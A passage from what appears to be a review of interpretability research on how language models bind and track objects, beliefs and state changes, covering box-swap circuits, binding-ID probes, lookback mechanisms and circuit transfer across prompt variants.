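|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84 | 66 | 49 | 59 |
| Two objects of the same kind | 56 | 73 | 27 | 74 |
| An object that comes back | 62 | 24 | 1 | 50 |

The researchers had predicted these errors from the model's internal workings, and the original task could not have revealed them. The two-pill case is the most convincing because the text is consistent and has a single right answer. The instruction to remove the hat from a box that does not contain it is impossible to follow, so a person might also guess that the writer had named the wrong box.

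The third prediction failed for the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which almost always listed the peach after it came back. Its repair rate of 50% is based on only about three failures. Either the later "Put" sentence outweighs the tag, or the model takes the order of the two operations into account. For CodeLlama-13B, erasing the tag repaired only a quarter of these failures. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model must also put the operations in the right order, and erasing a tag cannot help with that.

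The global drop in ranking also appeared in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models tested. It appeared in general-purpose models such as Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, so specialised training on code is probably not the cause. The prompt format may matter, however. Without worked examples, removing an object from another box had a stronger effect when that box was close to the queried one in the list. With two examples, this pattern disappeared in CodeLlama-13B but persisted in Gemma 2 9B.

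### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Oh and Demberg studied an operation that names boxes but no objects. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then has an instruction to swap the contents of Boxes R and S, a question about what Box R contains, and finally "Answer:".

The model cannot answer "sock" by finding a sentence that mentions the sock together with Box R. It could update the scene as it reads, attaching the sock to Box R at the swap. Oh and Demberg propose instead that the original bindings stay unchanged and the model changes which binding it looks up, which they call retrieval-conditioned rebinding.

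In terms of binding IDs, the tags that link each box to its object, the rabbit and Box R have ID 0, the sock and Box S have ID 1, and the toy and Box T have ID 2. A swap of boxes *i* and *j* gives the model a rule ρ for translating IDs:

ρ(*i*) = *j*, ρ(*j*) = *i*, and ρ(*k*) = *k* for any other box

For a question about Box R, the model starts with ID 0, translates it to ρ(0) = 1 and retrieves the object with ID 1, which is the sock.

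To test this, the researchers ran interchange interventions on Gemma 2 9B and found that information about the sock passes from its original mention to the end of the prompt in the later layers. Information about the two boxes instead passes mainly through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had rewritten the scene at the swap, information about the sock should also have passed through the boxes in the swap sentence.

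Oh and Demberg also replaced the vector at the full stop after the swap with one from a different prompt. This mainly affected the answer about the box in the original question, whereas replacing the vector at the final colon had a stronger effect and worked for all three boxes. They take this as evidence that the model resolves the binding when it retrieves the answer. But the model produces its answer at the final colon under either hypothesis, so a strong effect there is unsurprising. The weak effect at the full stop does not rule out a complete record either, because the model could spread such a record over several words, so the route taken by the sock is better evidence.

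### A circuit of 38 attention heads

The researchers then searched for the heads that carry out the rebinding. In Gemma 2 9B, they kept 38 of the 672 attention heads and replaced the output of the others with an average. With only those 38 heads intact, the model gave the right object the highest score of the three in 89% of prompts, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. The right object's average lead was 2.76, compared with 8.87 in the full model, so other heads also contribute.

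One group of heads in the circuit seems to pass on the answer's place in the list rather than its name. Oh and Demberg copied only these heads' attention patterns from a second prompt, in which the answer was the first object in the list. This raised the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, by 6.79. In a control, the second prompt had new objects, but its answer was at the same place in the list as the original prompt's. Copying the patterns from that prompt raised the score of its answer by only 0.26.

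Attention heads determine how much to attend to each earlier word by comparing a query vector at the current word with key vectors at the earlier words. If these heads match binding IDs, changing the ID in the query should redirect their attention to another box and its object. Changing the IDs in the keys should have the same effect, and the two changes should cancel out when made together. The table shows the circuit results for all four models and how far each change shifted attention towards the other ID. Accuracies are percentages, and shifts are changes in the logarithm of an attention ratio, with positive values indicating a shift towards the other ID.

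| Model | Heads in circuit | Circuit accuracy | Full accuracy | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 89 | 100 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 91 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 71 | 71 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 84 | 99 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

The results for Gemma 2 9B fit the explanation well. Gemma 3 12B shows the same pattern, but the effects are small. In the Llama models, changing the keys redirected attention, but changing the query did not. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the query had no larger effect than a random change (0.17), and the effects of changing both the query and the keys did not cancel out. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models share a strategy but implement it differently. For the Llama models, the evidence supports a compact circuit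 and binding information in the keys, but not the matching of IDs between query and keys.

The researchers are cautious about how far the results apply. The boxes have alphabetical names, each object is a single token, and the main task has only one swap. The circuits may leave out backup heads, and the edits to binding IDs assume that the model represents IDs as simple directions. The flow of information looked similar with five boxes and an extra, distracting swap, but they leave multiple swaps, "Put" and "Remove" operations, and more natural stories for future work.

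Multiple swaps would be a harder test of late retrieval. Suppose the prompt first swaps Boxes R and S, then Boxes S and T, and asks about Box T. The model has to work backwards from T to S and then from S to R to find the rabbit. Each step depends on the one before, so unless the model has combined the swaps before it reaches the question, it has to complete both steps in its remaining layers.

### Models trained to follow long sequences of rearrangements

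Small transformers can learn to combine changes in this way. Li, Guo and Andreas (*(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, 2025) trained models on sequences of permutations, each of which rearranges three or five objects. Most of the experiments used Pythia 160M. The training data contained about a million sequences of 100 permutations, and the model had to give the order of the objects after each permutation.

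Many of the models learned what the researchers call an associative algorithm instead of applying the permutations one by one. The algorithm relies on the fact that *a*₀*a*₁*a*₂*a*₃ = (*a*₀*a*₁)(*a*₂*a*₃). The first layer combines each permutation with its neighbour, the second combines pairs into groups of four, and the third makes groups of eight. Seven layers are enough for 100 permutations, since 2⁷ = 128.

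Replacing activations early in a sequence no longer changed the final answer once their information had moved to later positions. The length of the opening stretch that could be replaced without changing the answer grew exponentially with each layer. The accuracy of probes for the current order also rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer.

Other models first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a similar process to find the correct order. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Models that learned the purely associative method tended to do better on sequences longer than those in training.

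Tang and colleagues suggest that their models did not build up states through the layers because the answer to a box prompt appears in the text, and the operations name the objects they affect. A model can find and copy the right words, so computing intermediate states is less necessary than it is for a sequence of permutations, which contains no answer to copy.

Differences in training are another plausible reason. The permutation models had to output the state after every step, so the state had to be available at every position. CodeLlama-13B was not trained to report the contents of the boxes after each operation, and the prompt asks about only one box at the end.

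The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. In the associative algorithm, each layer holds the combined effect of the most recent changes, not an earlier state of the objects. Even if a model used this algorithm, a probe at the last word would not find earlier states in successive layers. Tang and colleagues' test is therefore good evidence against a model that applies operations one at a time, but it cannot rule out one that combines them in groups. In their conclusion, Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use such algorithms for situations described in ordinary language.

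### Events whose result the text does not state

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, in a small simulated file system where they can't just copy the answer. The first message lists which files are locked. Later messages report that a file's lock has been toggled but don't give its new state, so the model has to work it out from the toggle and the last known state.

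The researchers asked the models whether each file was currently locked and measured how well the answers separated locked files from unlocked ones. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the answers tend to be reversed.

| Model | Written value still correct | Written value outdated | Outdated, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
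| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to give the value stated in the text, even after a toggle had reversed it. A model that retrieves a stated fact without applying the later change would behave this way. The result also suggests that having no word to copy is not enough to make a model combine changes. The permutation models were trained extensively to do so, while the Qwen models had no training on this task.

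Qwen3-8B broke a lock in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. Writing out its reasoning before each action cut this to about 2%. Mozer and colleagues explain that written reasoning can help models in general because an intermediate result, once written down, becomes part of the input, and every layer can use it at later words. The experiments on boxes tested models that answered immediately, so they do not show how a model tracks objects when it can reason in writing first.

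### Predictions for stories about lost and duplicate objects

None of these experiments used stories, so what follows is a prediction. It assumes that verbs such as "lose" and "leave" produce a tag like the one for "Remove", which none of them tested.

Consider a ring that is lost and found again:

> Ruth lost her ring on the beach. In May a boy dug the ring out of the sand and put it in his tin. The boy's tin contains the

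If removal is global, the first sentence should make "ring" a less likely answer, even though the ring is now in the tin. A suitable comparison would change "lost" to "wore" and keep everything else the same. A model with an accurate record of the scene should give "ring" the same probability in both versions. If the tag causes any difference, erasing it at "ring" in the first sentence should restore the answer. The box results suggest that the effect would be clear in a model like CodeLlama-13B and almost absent in Llama 3.1 70B, which rarely failed when an object came back.

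Under late retrieval, by contrast, the model has no single record of where the ring is, so its answers to different questions about the same story may disagree. Its answer to one question might be that the boy has the ring, and its answer to what Ruth is wearing might include the ring. A probe should also find the ring's location much more easily after a question about the ring than at the end of the story.

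Now suppose that two people own the same kind of thing:

> Anna and Tom each had an umbrella. Anna left her umbrella on the train. When it began to rain, Tom opened his

Under global removal, Anna losing her umbrella should make the model less likely to predict "umbrella" as the thing Tom opens. The story could be compared with a version in which Anna carried her umbrella onto the train, so that both texts mention it equally often. This story may test large models better than the one about the ring, since Llama 3.1 70B failed on 27% of the prompts with two objects of the same kind.

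The effect could still be weaker than in the box task because the word order differs. In "Remove the pill from Box 0", the box comes after the pill, so it can't affect the tag on "pill". In "Anna left her umbrella on the train", the owner comes first, so the vector at "umbrella" can already reflect that the umbrella is Anna's. The model could then mark her umbrella as gone without affecting Tom's.

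## Intervention experiments on short stories and paraphrased text

Counterfactual pairs are hard to make from stories, so researchers have moved gradually from lists towards stories. They have padded lists with extra sentences, had a language model rewrite facts as a story, and tested models on short stories about what characters believe. None of these experiments uses a story written for readers.

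### Lists with filler between the items

In a story, many sentences can separate two mentions of the same object. Gur-Arieh and colleagues imitated this by putting filler between the clauses of a box list. They made 1,000 filler sentences with nothing to track, such as "this is a known fact". Each gap held up to 500 tokens of filler, so the longest prompts had about 10,000 extra tokens, the length of a fairly long short story. They then repeated their main intervention on Gemma 2 2B.

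The results hardly changed when padding made the text up to ten times as long. With more padding, the lexical mechanism, which finds a clause by the word in the question, had less influence on the answer. The positional mechanism gained slightly more influence overall but became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, information about position had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item, but remained stronger in the second half. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that these changes together may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

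They also varied the wording in two of their tasks by writing 12 versions of the sentence that links the items and choosing one at random for each clause. For example, one object might be "stored in" a box while another "ended up in" the next. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B used the same mixture of mechanisms as before.

These tests are good evidence that a model uses the same abstract variables when a list is longer and less uniform, since its answers still changed as they would if it used those variables. The researchers copied whole vectors between prompts of the same kind, so the tests do not show whether the variables occupy the same activation subspace in plain and padded lists.

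The filler also leaves out the other people and things that a story usually introduces between two mentions of a ring. The model may have to track those too, which is probably the hardest part of a story. The number of items affects the positional mechanism more than the length of the text does, so real story sentences would probably be harder for the model than filler of the same length.

### Finding the directions that bind words together

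In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used text that looks much more like a story. They wanted to read facts such as "Carol lives in Italy" from a model's activations without asking it anything. Their main model was Tulu 2 13B, which has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers.

To recover a fact, the researchers first need to recognise the words "Carol" and "Italy", and then establish that the two belong together. Simple probes can recognise the words. To link them, the researchers looked for the directions in the residual stream that hold the binding IDs, or tags. Earlier work had not shown how a name's tag relates to its country's tag.

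The new method erases the tags and then looks for changes that restore them:

1. The researchers start with a template such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." followed by a question about one of the two people.
2. They move the tags on both names to the midpoint between them, and do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, so it gives the correct country a probability of about 0.5.
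3. They add a vector *x* to the activations at "John" and subtract it from those at "Mary". They also add a vector *y* at "Spain" and subtract it at "Singapore".
4. They measure *F*(*x*, *y*), the probability of the correct country, averaged over questions about both people.

If *x* and *y* work as matching tags, *F* rises above 0.5. If they have nothing to do with each other, it does not. The researchers summarise this for all pairs of directions in a matrix of second derivatives, called a Hessian:

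*H* = ∇ₓ∇ᵧ*F*(*x*, *y*)

They then factorise the matrix as *H* = *USV*ᵀ, which ranks directions by how strongly they affect binding, and keep the top 50. The similarity between the tags at two tokens *s* and *t* is

*d*(*s*, *t*) = *z*ₛᵀ*US*²*U*ᵀ*z*ₜ

where *z*ₛ and *z*ₜ are the tokens' activations at layer 15, and *U* and *S* contain only the top 50 directions. This number should be higher for "John" and "Spain" than for "John" and "Singapore".

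To check that the model uses these directions, Feng and colleagues swapped them between two names in templates with three people. The model then swapped the two people's countries, even though the intervention affected only 50 of 5,120 dimensions. Swapping random directions did not have this effect.

The researchers also tried a common alternative, which adjusts a subspace by trial and error until swaps succeed. Using prompts about two people, this method found directions that could swap those two, but they failed to swap the second and third people in a longer prompt. The Hessian directions also came from prompts about two people, yet they could swap any two of the three people.

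### Reading those directions in a story

For their main test, Feng and colleagues generated 512 sets of facts, each giving the country, favourite food and occupation of two people. A template turned each set into six plain sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote these as a one-paragraph story and then translated it into Spanish. In one story, Carol lives in "the picturesque countryside of Italy", among apple orchards.

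The probes detect names, countries, foods and occupations at every token, then assign each attribute to the name with the most similar tag. The table compares their results with the model's answers when asked about each fact. The overlap score is the number of facts in both the true and recovered sets, divided by the number in either set.

| Text | All six facts right, asking the model (%) | All six facts right, probes (%) | Overlap, asking the model | Overlap, probes |
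|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 100 | 97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Story | 93 | 55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translation | 40 | 26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The probes recovered most individual facts, but they got at least one wrong in almost half of the stories. Much of this loss seems to come from failing to recognise words. The probes found every name in 99% of the stories, every country in 92%, every occupation in 88% and every food in 85%. If these errors are independent, all four probes would succeed in about 68% of the stories, which is close to the best possible score for the complete method. Wrong bindings would then explain only the drop from 68% to the observed 55%. With random directions in place of the Hessian ones, the method almost never got all six facts right.

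The researchers learned the probes' directions from templates alone, but they used some stories and translations to set how strong a signal had to be before a probe reported a word, so the method was slightly tuned to the new text.

The probes read the words of the story itself, with no question after it, so the tags must have been there before any question arrived. Another experiment supports this. When the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" in front of the stories, the model gave all six correct facts only 4% of the time, but the probes still recovered them 55% of the time. Early tagging is compatible with the finding that models work out the effects of a "Move" or "Put" sentence late, because nothing changes in these stories. A model may store fixed bindings as it reads and combine them with later changes only when it has to answer.

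The researchers conclude from a further template test that the directions contain a mixture of order and meaning. The text names Alice and Bob, then continues, "The latter lives in Germany. The former lives in France." The probes recovered both facts in 44% of these prompts. Random pairing would be right 25% of the time, and matching the first name with the first country would never be right. A story that finishes with one person before introducing the next would not reveal the directions' reliance on order, because the names and their attributes come in the same order.

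Probes on the stories provide evidence that bindings in templates and in model-written prose occupy a similar activation subspace, but all of the swaps used templates. Dai and colleagues later compared the Hessian method with their own grid of people and relations on the same model, also using templates. The missing experiment would swap the activations of Carol and Samuel, the other person in her story, along the 50 directions and ask the model where Carol lives. It would have to change every mention of both people, because a tag left on a later "she" could restore the original answer.

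### How a lookback retrieves a belief

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) built very simple stories in which they could change one element at a time. They used these stories to trace a mechanism in detail, then looked for parts of it in less regular text.

The CausalToM dataset consists of stories that a program generates from four templates. Each story has two characters, two objects and two states. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. "Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer", and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. A question might ask what Bob believes the bottle contains, and the answer is "beer". If the question is what Bob believes is in Carla's cup and he has not seen her fill it, the answer is "unknown".

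The main experiments used Llama 3 70B Instruct, which answered about 95% of such questions correctly. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, and the model could correctly answer the questions about all of them.

Prakash and colleagues argue that the model retrieves the drink through two lookbacks. Each lookback relies on two copies of the same piece of information. One copy, the address, sits next to the information to be retrieved, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. When the pointer matches the address, an attention head brings the payload to that later token.

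For a question about Bob's bottle, the steps are as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at "Bob" and "bottle" contain ordering IDs, which mark Bob as the first character and the bottle as the first object.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "beer" contains copies of both IDs, which serve as its address. It also contains the ordering ID of the beer itself, "first state", which is the payload.
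3. Pointer copies of Bob's and the bottle's IDs travel through the question and reach the last token by layer 34. They match the address at "beer", so the model retrieves "first state". This is the binding lookback.
4. In layers 34 to 52, the last token holds "first state", but not yet the word "beer".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses "first state" as a new pointer and retrieves "beer". This is the answer lookback.

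The clearest evidence is for the answer lookback. In one story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the answer to a question about Carla's cup is "coffee". In another story, Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the "tea" story into the "coffee" story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. But when they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the "coffee" story. The vector at those layers must therefore have held something like "first state".

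A second experiment tested the addresses. The researchers swapped the two sentences about drinks, then copied the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" from this version into the same words in the original story. The words stayed the same, but their ordering IDs changed. Copying the vectors in layers 33 to 38 made the model answer with the other drink.

To find where the IDs come from, the researchers replaced the vectors at the characters and objects with those from a story in reverse order. If this changes both the pointer and the address, the two should still match and the answer should stay the same. If they hold the vectors at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changes and the model should give the other drink. Both predictions were correct.

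### Stories in which one character watches another

Some versions of the stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions," so Bob knows what is in Carla's cup. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a third lookback, the visibility lookback, to add Carla's knowledge to Bob's.

Researchers ran a model on a story in which Bob cannot see Carla and replaced some of its activations with those from a story in which he can. Replacing the activations for the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink in layers 10 to 23. Replacing those for the question and the end of the prompt had this effect only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither change worked alone, but both together did. The researchers infer that the sentence's activations hold an address and the later words' activations hold a pointer to it, so changing only one creates a mismatch.

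This is weaker evidence than the "beer" result, because changing either place alone might also fail if the model had moved only part of the information from the visibility sentence by layer 24. The researchers could not establish what the lookback retrieves. Their best guess, based on blocking attention between sentences, is that it retrieves the ordering ID of the character being watched.

The same experiments gave similar results in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 14B. When stories had three characters, objects and states, none of the three models could reliably handle the visibility sentences. In stories without these sentences, Qwen 2.5 14B still used the binding and answer lookbacks.

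The prompts also differ from ordinary reading because each begins with instructions to track every character's beliefs and with rules about how characters form them. A model may organise information differently when the prompt indicates in advance what kind of question will follow.

### The same tests on BigToM

Prakash and colleagues then tested parts of this mechanism on BigToM, an existing set of stories about true and false beliefs. GPT-4 wrote the stories, although Prakash and colleagues call BigToM a real-world benchmark. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), which introduced the dataset, reports that researchers designed a template of story elements and GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each. In one story, a barista called Noor has oat milk in a pitcher, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. What Noor believes is in the pitcher depends on whether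 she sees the swap.

The stories are more varied than those in CausalToM, and their events change the state of an object. But it is hard to change one fact without contradicting the rest of the story. In one example from Prakash and colleagues, someone opens a gate and causes a flood, so the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays closed. The researchers therefore could not repeat every experiment, and they describe the results as preliminary. The table shows the layers of Llama 3 70B Instruct in which each intervention worked.

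| What the researchers replaced | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs at the characters and objects in the story | 20–34 | Not tested |
| Address and payload at the word for the state | 33–38 | Not tested |
| Pointer to the answer, at the last token | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| The answer itself, at the last token | After 56 | After 59 |
| The sentence about what a character saw | 10–23 | Up to 17 |
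| The words after that sentence | After 31 | After 26 |
| Both the sentence and the later words | After 10 | All |

The answer lookback carried over best. In one example, the correct answer to Noor's story is "almond milk", the second state, and the correct answer to a different story is "thrilling plot", its first state. Copying the last token's vector from the other story into Noor's in layers 33 to 51 produced "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story. As with "beer", this is not the correct answer to either story. The two stories have no subject in common, so this result is strong evidence that the vector holds an abstract choice between two states.

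It is less clear that this choice represents order in the text. Oat milk is the first state the story mentions, but it is also what the pitcher held before the swap, so the copied vector could mean "the state before the change". The published question about Noor also asks whether the pitcher contains "oat milk or almond milk", so "first" could even refer to the first option in a question of this form. A test could distinguish these possibilities by using a story that mentions the almond milk first and later explains what it replaced, with a question that names neither milk.

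The researchers also tested the character's ordering ID at the name in the question. They replaced one story's question with another's, which named someone the first story did not mention, and the model answered "unknown". When they copied in the vector at that name from the other story, in layers 9 to 28, the model gave the state it would give for the character in the first story. An ordering ID for "first character" would have this effect, but a more general signal that the story mentions this person could also have it, because the test did not make the model choose between two characters.

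The visibility results have the same general pattern in both datasets, although the layers differ somewhat. They also have the same weakness.

In the central step of the binding lookback, the word for a state holds the IDs of its character and object. Nobody has tested this step on BigToM, which matters because BigToM includes changes of state. "Oat milk" and "almond milk" both describe the contents of the same pitcher, so both might hold the same IDs. The model would then need something else to choose between them. This problem does not arise in CausalToM, where no object receives a second state.

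### Similar variables in different subspaces

The BigToM experiments support the idea that a model uses some of the same abstract variables in templates and in model-written stories, but not the stronger idea that these variables occupy the same activation subspace. Prakash and colleagues found that the directions for the answer pointer differed significantly between CausalToM and BigToM, although the pointer seemed to have the same function in both. They did not compare the attention heads between the two datasets.

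Feng and colleagues' directions from templates still worked as probes on stories, but the two studies differ in ways that may explain the apparent conflict. Feng and colleagues read the tags on names and attributes in the story, while Prakash and colleagues examined a pointer at the end of the question. The stories by GPT-3.5 Turbo also contained the same facts as the templates, whereas BigToM has its own characters, objects and events.

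The training method may also affect which subspace is found. Prakash and colleagues trained a filter to select directions that changed the answer as predicted in 80 examples. Feng and colleagues had already shown that a subspace trained on successful swaps can fail when the text has only one more person in it. Training could therefore produce different-looking subspaces even if the model used much the same directions on both datasets. Prakash and colleagues give no figures for their comparison. A direct test would use the directions from CausalToM, without adjustment, to move the pointer in a BigToM story. If the model's answer still switched from almond milk to oat milk, the same subspace would work for both kinds of text.

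### What "first" means when characters keep returning

In the restaurant story, Bob is named before Carla in the opening sentence. He also acts before her and fills the first container with the first drink. All of these orders can come apart in even a slightly freer text:

> Bob held the door while Carla filled the cup with coffee. Then he filled the bottle with beer.

Bob is now the first character mentioned, but beer is the second drink, so a model that matched the first character with the first drink would wrongly assign the coffee to Bob. A lookback could avoid this mistake, because the vector at "beer" can hold Bob's ordering ID alongside the drink's own. This requires the model to resolve "he" to Bob and copy his ID to the later sentence.

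There is a little evidence that models can link a phrase to the person it refers to in templated text. Feng and colleagues plotted the similarity between tags in a text that introduces Greg and Laura and then calls them "the former" and "the latter". The tags on these phrases matched those of the right person, whichever phrase came first. The researchers did not test whether changing the tags on the phrases changed the model's answers. Pronouns and descriptions in a story can also be much harder to resolve.

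If each character keeps one ID throughout a story, the order of first mention seems the most practical basis for it. A character's place in that order is fixed at first appearance, whereas the order of latest mention keeps changing. If IDs followed latest mention, a left-to-right model would have to keep assigning new ones and could not correct those already stored at earlier words. In the grid that Dai and colleagues found, relations were mostly numbered by first mention, but this does not establish that characters are too.

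Alternatively, the model might restart its numbering of characters in each scene. The third character to enter a room would then be numbered third, even if she were the fortieth in the novel. This would keep the numbers small, which could help because the positional mechanism becomes imprecise with long lists. But two characters from different scenes could then have the same ID, and the model would need their names, or some record of the scene, to tell them apart.

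Prompts that change one kind of order at a time could help decide between these accounts. *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a blog post by jackransome, uses prompts in the style of CausalToM that shuffle both the order in which people are introduced and the order in which they receive their drinks. The prompts also contain random padding, so a person's place in the sequence does not determine the number of tokens before the name. Interventions on such prompts could test whether the drink the model retrieves depends on the order of introduction, the order of the actions or the distance in the text. Testing whether the numbering starts again would require a story with several scenes.

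### Longer stories about nested beliefs

Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of lookback experiments on longer or freer stories. The closest later work, *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), used stories of several paragraphs to study questions about what one character thinks another thinks. It tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, which had to answer without written reasoning.

The study measured how much an answer's probability fell when the model could not attend to a given paragraph. For correct answers, hiding the paragraph with the event that settled the whole question lowered the log-probability by 12 to 17 nats. A drop of 12 nats makes an answer more than 160,000 times less likely. Hiding paragraphs that settled only part of the question had much less effect.

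Many wrong answers were correct answers to a simpler question. When asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks, a model might report only what Anna thinks Ben thinks. With four levels of belief, such answers made up 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's. In these cases, the paragraph that mattered most was usually the one that answered the simpler question (81% for one model and 90% for the other). The models apparently relied on a real event from the story, but one that belonged to the wrong point of view.

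These results fit the idea that a model selects stored information according to the question, and they extend it to text much longer than a CausalToM story. But hiding a paragraph removes every name, event and tag in it at once, so this intervention shows where the evidence for an answer was, but not whether the model used an ordering ID to find it.

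## Whether the same components are used when the wording changes

The experiments on stories compared abstract variables and, in a few cases, activation subspaces, but not attention heads. Researchers compare components by finding a circuit on one kind of prompt and testing it on another, but nobody appears to have done this with a box list and a story. The nearest evidence comes from different versions of the box prompt, and from simpler abilities that researchers have also tested on web pages and Wikipedia.

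### Circuits for different versions of a box prompt

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 17 versions of a static box prompt. One example puts medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then ends with "Box D contains the". Seven versions list between two and eight objects. Eight more list eight objects, but each asks about a different place in the list. The other two list two objects each. One separates the clauses with full stops instead of commas, and the other names the boxes by colour. Most versions change the length of the list or the position of the answer, and very few change the words.

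The researchers searched for a circuit on 600 prompts of each version and tested it on 200 others. Their circuits consist of edges, which are connections that carry one component's output to another, and they kept the 5% of edges with the largest estimated effect on the answer. To test a circuit, they replaced the signal on every other edge with its value from a counterfactual prompt, which has the same list but asks about a box that is not in it. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

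*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is the right answer's lead over the wrong ones, and "nothing" means that every edge carries its counterfactual value. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1, or 100%. It can score higher if some edges outside it reduce the right answer's lead.

Rai and colleagues measured transfer by running one version's circuit on another version's test prompts and comparing its score with that of the circuit they had found for the second version. They counted a transfer as failed only if the first circuit scored lower by more than chance variation in the test prompts would explain. They estimated that variation by scoring the same circuit on pairs of random resamples of the prompts and taking the 95th percentile of the differences within pairs.

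They compared 101 pairs of versions that differed in one respect, across Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The circuits transferred in both directions in 28 pairs and in only one direction in 70. In the other three pairs, neither circuit passed on the other version. All three involve the last of the eight positions, as the table shows (faithfulness in percent).

| Model | Circuit found on | Tested on | Faithfulness | Circuit found on the tested version |
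|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Third object | Eighth | 39 | 93 |
| | Eighth object | Third | 96 | 108 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fourth object | Eighth | 63 | 93 |
| | Eighth object | Fourth | 92 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | First object | Eighth | 52 | 91 |
| | Eighth object | First | 79 | 97 |

Rai and colleagues consider these pairs their strongest evidence that a model can use different mechanisms within one task. That is generous for Qwen, whose circuit for the eighth object still reproduces 92% of the model's behaviour on questions about the fourth. The shortfall of 5.9 points barely exceeds the threshold of 5.3. The results are equally consistent with finding the last object using most of the components used for earlier ones, plus some others. Qwen's circuits for the first and eighth objects also fit this explanation. The circuit for the first object scores only 27% on questions about the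 eighth, while the circuit for the eighth does better on questions about the first than the first object's own circuit does. The Llama pair is more convincing because both shortfalls are well above the threshold.

The mixture of mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues described could explain part of this. The mixture changes between the middle of a list and its ends, so one would expect differences like those in Qwen. It less easily explains Llama's difference between the first and last objects. Rai and colleagues measured how well the circuits work but not which of these mechanisms they carry out.

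Their choice of counterfactual also limits what the circuits can contain. The two prompts are identical until the question names a box, so a left-to-right model has the same activations throughout the list in both. The search therefore cannot detect whether any components tag the objects as the model reads the list. The results concern retrieval and do not show whether the model stores bindings in the same way in every version.

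Even changing the punctuation had some effect. In Llama, the circuit found on prompts with full stops scored 47% on prompts with commas, compared with 65% for the comma circuit. On prompts with full stops, the comma circuit did slightly better than the full-stop circuit. Replacing letters with colours had less effect. The letter circuit scored 73% on colour prompts, compared with 83% for the colour circuit, and the colour circuit did at least as well as the letter circuit on letter prompts.

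### Agreement circuits that share almost no edges

Researchers have studied a wider range of sentence patterns for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 template prompts. They chose a circuit size at which the average error was below 20% of the full model's behaviour, then measured the overlap between each pair of circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either.

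The templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia 160M and in two other tasks. In one example, patching in a circuit from another prompt should have encouraged plural verbs, but the model favoured singular ones. The researchers argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express the task in an unlimited number of ways.

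This is a much sharper division than Rai and colleagues found among box prompts, but some of the agreement templates differ in more than wording. The verb has to agree with the first noun after "The key from the cabinets", while the next verb has to agree with the second noun after "The keys that the man", so a model could reasonably process the two differently. Overlap is also measured by shared edges, so two circuits could share many attention heads and still score near zero if the heads are connected differently.

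### An agreement circuit tested on Wikipedia

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a circuit for agreement in Pythia 1B, made up of 18 neurons and one attention head, that worked across several sentence patterns. They built it partly by hand, using templates such as "The guard near the doctors", and tested it on other templates and on 80 sentence openings from Wikipedia.

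They measured the circuit's necessity and sufficiency, both as percentages. For necessity, they replaced the circuit's activations with averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb disappeared. For sufficiency, they replaced the activations with those from a copy of the sentence in which the subject was changed from singular to plural, or the reverse, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards its preference in that copy.

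| Text | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" | 78 | 83 |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86 | 89 |
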